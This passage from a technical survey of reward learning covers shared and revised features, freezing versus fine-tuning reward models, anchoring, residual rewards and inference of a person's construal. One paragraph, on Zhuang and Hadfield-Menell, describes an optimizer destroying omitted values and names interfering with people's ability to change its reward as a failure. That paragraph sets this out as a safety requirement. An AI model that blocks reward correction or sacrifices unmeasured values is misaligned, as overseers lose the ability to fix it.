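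One response is to include everyone's features and let each person's feedback set the weights. Irrelevant features add little to the amount of feedback the learner needs, but two versions of the same feature are strongly correlated, so learning a separate weight for each takes many more comparisons. The learner can reduce the number of comparisons by asking about situations where the two versions differ, such as a knife just inside one person's danger zone and just outside another's.

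Joint learning has a version of this problem too, because the people who supply the comparisons shape the features. With an explicit list of features, a guest can at least read it and point out what is missing. The detection tests by Bobu and colleagues don't address such disagreements, because the researchers told every participant what to teach.

### Revising features after deployment

People can add features to a robot through traces, and FLEX can add or remove them in response to a spoken correction. After such a change, the old weights may be wrong because they were compensating for the missing feature. If the robot kept recordings of the paths that people compared, it can compute the new feature for each path and refit the weights without asking people to repeat their answers. It can't do this if it kept only the old feature totals.

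Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyzed what people can achieve by updating an incomplete reward at regular intervals. If the system might destroy an omitted attribute for a negligible gain, the only safe choice is to switch the system off immediately. If it never wastes resources, people can base the reward on the attributes that currently add the most true value per unit of resources, and optimizing that reward improves matters for a while. The system must not change the world faster than people can respond, or interfere with their ability to change its reward.

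If the system can also hold the omitted attributes constant, repeated revision leads to the best possible outcome. Each new reward covers the attribute that adds the most value per unit and the one that adds the least. In the square-root example, suppose the system starts at (2, 0.9, 0.1), with a value of 2.68. There, c adds the most per unit and a adds the least, so the first reward covers those two and b is held constant. Optimizing this reward gives (1.05, 0.9, 1.05), with a value of 2.998. The next reward includes b, and further rounds approach (1, 1, 1).

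Neth objects that people use incomplete rewards because they can't measure everything they value, but this procedure requires them to know the effect of every attribute at every step. A more modest rule is to stop optimizing when things start getting worse, build a better reward and try again. This rule doesn't guarantee the best outcome, or even an improvement, and it requires people to notice the harm while they can still stop it.

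## Combining the two strategies

People can secure features first and still let feedback about the reward change them later. Once a robot can measure height, tilt and distance from the laptop, reward training can leave those features alone, adjust them a little or rewrite them. A single loss covers the whole range:

L = L_reward(θ, w) + λ × (average squared change in φ)

Here L_reward is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and the second term compares the features with their values before reward training. When λ is zero, the features can change freely, as in ordinary fine-tuning, and as λ approaches infinity, they become fixed.

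Whether it is best to freeze the features or keep adjusting them seems to depend on where they came from. Bobu et al. froze the features that SIRL learned from questions about similarity, and Forsey-Smerek et al. froze the calibrated features learned from questions about single features. Both groups let the joint learners keep adjusting their features.

Keeping the features fixed makes sense when each new reward comes with little feedback. If the features already measure what the person cares about, a few comparisons can do little to improve them and may add noise. But features fitted to other people's preferences may lack something the new reward depends on. Fine-tuning the features can add it, and should work better as the number of comparisons grows.

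### Why fine-tuning can spoil good features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues drew attention to a side effect of fine-tuning in 2022, in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. A small example shows how it happens. Suppose a robot's laptop feature works for both black and silver laptops, only one of which is ever on the table:

φ = b₁ × (distance from a black laptop) + b₂ × (distance from a silver laptop)

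Both b₁ and b₂ start at the correct value, 1. The person's true weight on laptop distance is 3, a new reward head starts at w = 0, and every comparison happens to involve a black laptop.

To fit the comparisons, w × b₁ has to reach 3, and gradient descent gets there by raising both numbers. With small steps of the same size for both, w² − b₁² stays constant, so training ends with w at about 1.59 and b₁ at about 1.88. b₂ stays the same because no comparison involves a silver laptop. The robot now gives distance from a black laptop the correct weight of 3, but it gives distance from a silver one a weight of only 1.59. More comparisons with black laptops would not reveal the error.

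The remedy is to train the head first with the features frozen, which raises w to 3. When the features are then unfrozen, the average gradient is already zero, so b₁ stays at 1 and the silver laptop also gets a weight of 3. Real features are never this good, and fine-tuning will still change them. But fine-tuning then starts with smaller prediction errors and a head that weighs the features sensibly, whereas a new head pushes the features in more or less arbitrary directions.

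A penalty on changes to φ also works here. For any λ above zero, w = 3 and b₁ = 1 is the only solution that fits the comparisons and incurs no penalty. Freezing the feature would work too, but it would preserve any fault the feature started with.

### Freezing parts of a language reward model

In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) included frozen models among the baselines for a new kind of reward model. They trained language models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on 400,000 comparisons, then tested them on new comparisons from the same source and on two outside benchmarks, RewardBench and HHH-Alignment. Some of the models gave each answer a score, while others read both answers and wrote "A" or "B".

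| Model | Same source | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, scores | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| 8B, scores, partly frozen | 66.6% | 74.9% | 77.5% |
| 8B, writes a letter | 66.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| 8B, writes a letter, partly frozen | 65.4% | 82.6% | 80.1% |
| 3B, scores | 68.3% | 72.8% | 76.1% |
| 3B, scores, partly frozen | 63.0% | 70.5% | 67.5% |
| 3B, writes a letter | 65.3% | 78.8% | 77.2% |
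| 3B, writes a letter, partly frozen | 63.7% | 76.8% | 75.4% |

Freezing lowered accuracy on familiar data every time. On the outside benchmarks, it usually helped the larger model and always hurt the smaller one. Perhaps the larger model's features already contained more of what the task needed, but two models are too few to establish this.

The biggest gain, 2.6 points on RewardBench, is weak evidence for freezing a representation because it came from the models that write a letter. In those models, Wang and colleagues froze only the embeddings, the numbers that stand for each word before the first layer processes them, and all the later layers could still change. The scoring models are a better test because the researchers froze the base model's features. Those models gained 0.8 and 1.5 points at the larger size and lost 2.3 and 8.6 at the smaller.

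GRAM prepares the features first but doesn't freeze them. In the first stage, the model learns to write two answers to each request, without labels showing which one people preferred. In the second, it learns to pick the better answer, and all its parameters can change. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 70.4 percent on familiar comparisons, 85.1 on RewardBench and 85.4 on HHH-Alignment, better than either frozen version on all three. Part of the improvement may come from label smoothing, which trains the model to be less confident in each label, but smoothing alone added less than a point on RewardBench.

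The first stage helped most when its material resembled the final task. With 5,000 labeled comparisons of summaries, an ordinary reward model reached 56.5 percent accuracy. GRAM reached 67.4 percent when the first stage contained no summaries and 74.7 percent when it contained only summaries. Both stages therefore matter, although neither involved asking people about features.

### Anchoring features to where they started

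Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested settings between freezing the features and letting them change freely. They studied how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supply the labels. They trained a small language model on half of a preference dataset, used it to label the other half, and trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on those labels. They tested the larger model on new comparisons from the same dataset and on other datasets with the same broad aim, such as helpfulness.

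The ANCHOR method keeps a frozen copy of the larger model as it was before reward training. For every word of an answer, it compares the final-layer features of the frozen copy with those of the model being trained, and adds λ times the average squared difference to the loss. The table shows the results for a Llama model trained on the dataset HelpSteer3.

| λ | HelpSteer3 (familiar) | Anthropic Helpful (new) | UltraFeedback (new) |
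|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary fine-tuning) | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| 0.0001 | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| 0.001 | 76.7% | 60.1% | 70.6% |
| 0.01 | 76.6% | 58.2% | 70.2% |

Every anchored model beat ordinary fine-tuning, and the weakest anchor, 0.0001, did best. The best model also moved further from its starting features than the strongly anchored ones did, so the features needed some change. An even weaker anchor might do better, since 0.0001 was the smallest positive value tested. Le and colleagues did not include a fully frozen model, which would be the other end of the range.

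To check what the features contained, they also froze each trained model and fitted a new linear head to HelpSteer3's original labels. On Anthropic Helpful, the new head was right 60.0 percent of the time with the anchored features and 55.1 percent with the ordinary ones. Ordinary fine-tuning had evidently made some useful information harder for a linear head to recover, as in the silver laptop example.

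Simpler ways of limiting change, such as stopping early or training fewer parameters, brought smaller gains. Penalizing changes to the parameters instead of the features did slightly better than ANCHOR on UltraFeedback (72.9 percent) but worse on Anthropic Helpful (57.1 percent).

The gains were smaller across all the datasets and both families of models. On unfamiliar datasets, the anchored models scored an average of 5.5 points below models trained on those datasets' own labels, compared with 6.4 points for ordinary fine-tuning. A model trained on correct labels from the wrong dataset was still 5.2 points behind, so most of that gap comes from differences between the datasets. In one case, anchoring lowered the accuracy of a Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 from 59.4 to 56.8 percent on Anthropic Helpful. Anchoring a model to its old features can't resolve a disagreement between two groups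 of annotators about what makes an answer helpful.

### A small head on frozen features

In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) froze all the features of Qwen3-VL, a model that processes images and text, and trained only a linear head on them. The smallest head has 2,048 weights. The training pairs needed no human preferences. The better answer in each pair was a caption from the web, and the worse one was usually the same caption with an error added, such as the wrong color for a fence.

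The score depended on which layer supplied the features. For the 4-billion-parameter model, a head on the sixth layer from the top scored 63.3 percent on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench, while a head on the last layer scored 57.5. Researchers used labeled data only to choose the layer. With the largest model, the method reached 72.4 percent on VL-RewardBench, compared with 65.8 for GPT-4o.

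Li and colleagues also compared frozen and fine-tuned versions of the smallest model, using 15,000 training pairs for each. The VL-RewardBench figures exclude examples that overlap with the curated training data.

| Training pairs | Features | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated comparisons | Frozen | 57.7% | 67.2% |
| Curated comparisons | Fine-tuned | 68.6% | 72.7% |
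| Captions with added errors | Frozen | 67.3% | 74.7% |

With the curated pairs, freezing the features lowered the score on the first benchmark by 11 points. Training a head on frozen features with the altered captions nearly made up the difference, although those captions were longer and gave it more than twice as much text. Whether freezing substantially lowers the score therefore depends on the comparisons as well as the features.

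With frozen features, the head can still learn spurious correlations by giving weight to the wrong features. On a section of Multimodal RewardBench where answer length predicts the label, the smallest model scored 99.8 percent and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 18.7 percent. The same training method had made length lower the reward in one model and raise it in the other.

Rewards can also differ even when their benchmark scores are similar. Li and colleagues trained two heads on the same frozen features but on different kinds of caption errors. The heads scored 59.7 and 60.3 percent on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench. On VL-RewardBench, the second head did better on questions about hallucination, where an answer describes things that aren't in the image (78.4 percent to 72.0), and the first did better on reasoning questions (63.4 to 56.8).

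Benchmark scores poorly predicted how well a head could choose among a model's own answers. The researchers collected 3,462 pairs of answers from the models that the reward would later judge, and an automatic check marked one answer in each pair as right and the other as wrong. When a head trained on these pairs picked the best of 16 captions, the hallucination rate was 5.1 points lower than without selection. Heads trained on altered web captions brought no improvement, yet two of them scored 66.9 and 68.2 percent on VL-RewardBench, compared with 61.5 percent for the head trained on the models' own answers.

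The same automatic check labeled the training captions and measured the result, so the experiment shows that the captions mentioned absent objects less often, but not that they were better overall. The frozen features made a good reward possible, but the reward the head learned depended on the comparisons.

### Adding a correction to an existing reward

Another way to combine the strategies is to leave a whole reward fixed and learn what it gets wrong. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, write the reward as

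r(s, a) = r⁰(s, a) + r′(s, a, r⁰(s, a))

The prior reward r⁰ might be a handwritten formula, code from a language model, or a reward learned from demonstrations. The correction r′ is a neural network that takes in the situation, the action and the prior's score. Training keeps r⁰ fixed and adjusts r′ so that their sum fits people's comparisons under the Bradley–Terry formula.

Suppose the prior rewards only distance from the laptop, and gives a detour with a tilted cup 0.7 more reward than a shorter path with a level cup. A person chooses the shorter path. If the correction favors that path by 1.5, the total reward favors it by 0.8, and the predicted chance of the person's choice is 69 percent. The prior had no feature for tilt, but the correction can learn one from the raw situation. This avoids the worst problem with a frozen list of features, but it has the usual risks of joint learning.

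The correction is limited to values between −1 and 1 at each moment, so it can outweigh a prior of similar size but not a much larger one. Cao and colleagues therefore scale down very large priors.

They developed this structure partly because fine-tuning had failed. In a simulated task where a robot arm presses a button, they first learned a reward from demonstrations. Fine-tuning that reward with comparisons got the robot to only 20 percent success, while adding a correction to it got the robot to 100 percent. The first stage had minimized squared error, and when fine-tuning switched to the Bradley–Terry loss, the gradient fell almost to zero and the reward model stopped learning.

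This failure differs from feature distortion, in which the features change too much. It may be specific to this training setup, since Cao and colleagues measured the gradient on one task. Language reward models also change objectives between pretraining and preference training, and they usually keep learning.

In simulated tasks, robots generally learned faster with corrected rewards than with PEBBLE, an established method that learns the whole reward from comparisons. They also did better when some of the comparison labels were wrong. With 10 percent of the labels reversed, a robot with a handwritten prior pressed the button successfully 98.8 percent of the time, compared with 16.0 percent for a method without a prior. With 15 percent reversed, the figures were 46.0 and 2.3 percent.

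When Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of the handwritten reward that served as the prior, the robot still learned to press the button every time, because the correction could use the prior's score as an input and learn that low scores were good. On a door-unlocking task, though, the reversed prior made learning slower than using no prior.

A plausible prior can mislead too. For a simulated walking robot, GPT-5 wrote a reward that added up points for speed, upright posture and height, so a robot could earn half the maximum reward by standing still at the right height. Learning was slower than with a prior that rewarded only an upright posture, apparently because the correction had to cancel the reward for standing still.

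Computer programs supplied nearly all the comparisons in these experiments. In a small test with people, five volunteers gave 400 comparisons for a window-opening task, and the robot again learned faster than with PEBBLE. But the screen showed the volunteers each clip's total true reward as a guide, which a household user would not have.

### Inferring what a person wants and what they noticed

So far, joint learning has meant fitting a flexible network to feedback. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) use a much more constrained method, in which the learner jointly infers what a person wants and how that person sees the situation. They call the person's simplified picture of the world a construal.

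In their example, Alice is walking to get coffee. She prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. If she doesn't know the building is unlocked, she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows will conclude that she likes fast food.

Let R be the reward, T̃ the person's picture of which moves are possible, and ζ their path. The learner computes

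P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

The last term is how likely each combination of reward and picture of the world seemed beforehand. The term before it is the chance that someone with that combination would take the observed path. Ordinary IRL uses the true map in place of T̃.

Rane and colleagues turned the story into three small mazes, each with a pink goal and a yellow one. The blocks look solid, but some have light-colored notches that people can walk through. In the hardest case, a person prefers pink but doesn't notice the notches. They go to pink in the first maze, where an open route leads to it, but to yellow in the other two, because pink seems unreachable.

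A simplified calculation shows why the two methods disagree. Suppose all four combinations of preference and awareness are equally likely at first. Someone who sees a way to both goals picks their favorite 90 percent of the time, and someone who sees a way to only one goes there. The chance of the choices pink, yellow, yellow is then:

| Preference | Notices the notches | Does not notice |
|---|---|---|
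| Pink | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Yellow | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

A learner that assumes everyone notices the notches uses only the first column and gives yellow a 90 percent chance of being the favorite. A learner that considers both columns gives pink an 83 percent chance. Rane and colleagues' full model, which also uses the route the person took, favors pink too, while their reward-only model strongly favors yellow.

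The learner needs the first maze. If it saw only the two walks to yellow, the joint calculation would give pink a 36 percent chance, because someone who doesn't notice the notches would go to yellow whatever they preferred. Joint inference helps with this ambiguity only if some of the behavior distinguishes between the explanations.

One hundred people watched replays of the same walks and judged what each walker preferred. In the hard case, 70 percent correctly said pink, and in the three easier cases, 98 or 99 percent were right. People's average answers correlated with the joint model's at 0.97 and with the reward-only model's at 0.76, but each figure is based on only four cases. The instructions had told participants that walkers might overlook the notches and would always choose their favorite color if they thought they could reach it. The study therefore shows that people can reason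 this way when given the possible explanations, but it doesn't show how often they think of those explanations themselves.

This is joint inference, but the learner has little room to invent a spurious feature because it can choose only among beliefs about the world that a person might plausibly hold, and each one has to explain the whole path. The robot also doesn't have to adopt the person's mistake. Once it has inferred that Alice wants the bakery, it can plan with the true map and show her the way through the unlocked building.

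The drawback of this constraint is that somebody has to supply the possible construals. Rane and colleagues wrote theirs by hand and acknowledge that real situations have far too many features for that. If Alice avoids the bakery because of a dog in the courtyard, and no hypothesis includes the dog, the learner will divide probability among explanations that are all wrong.
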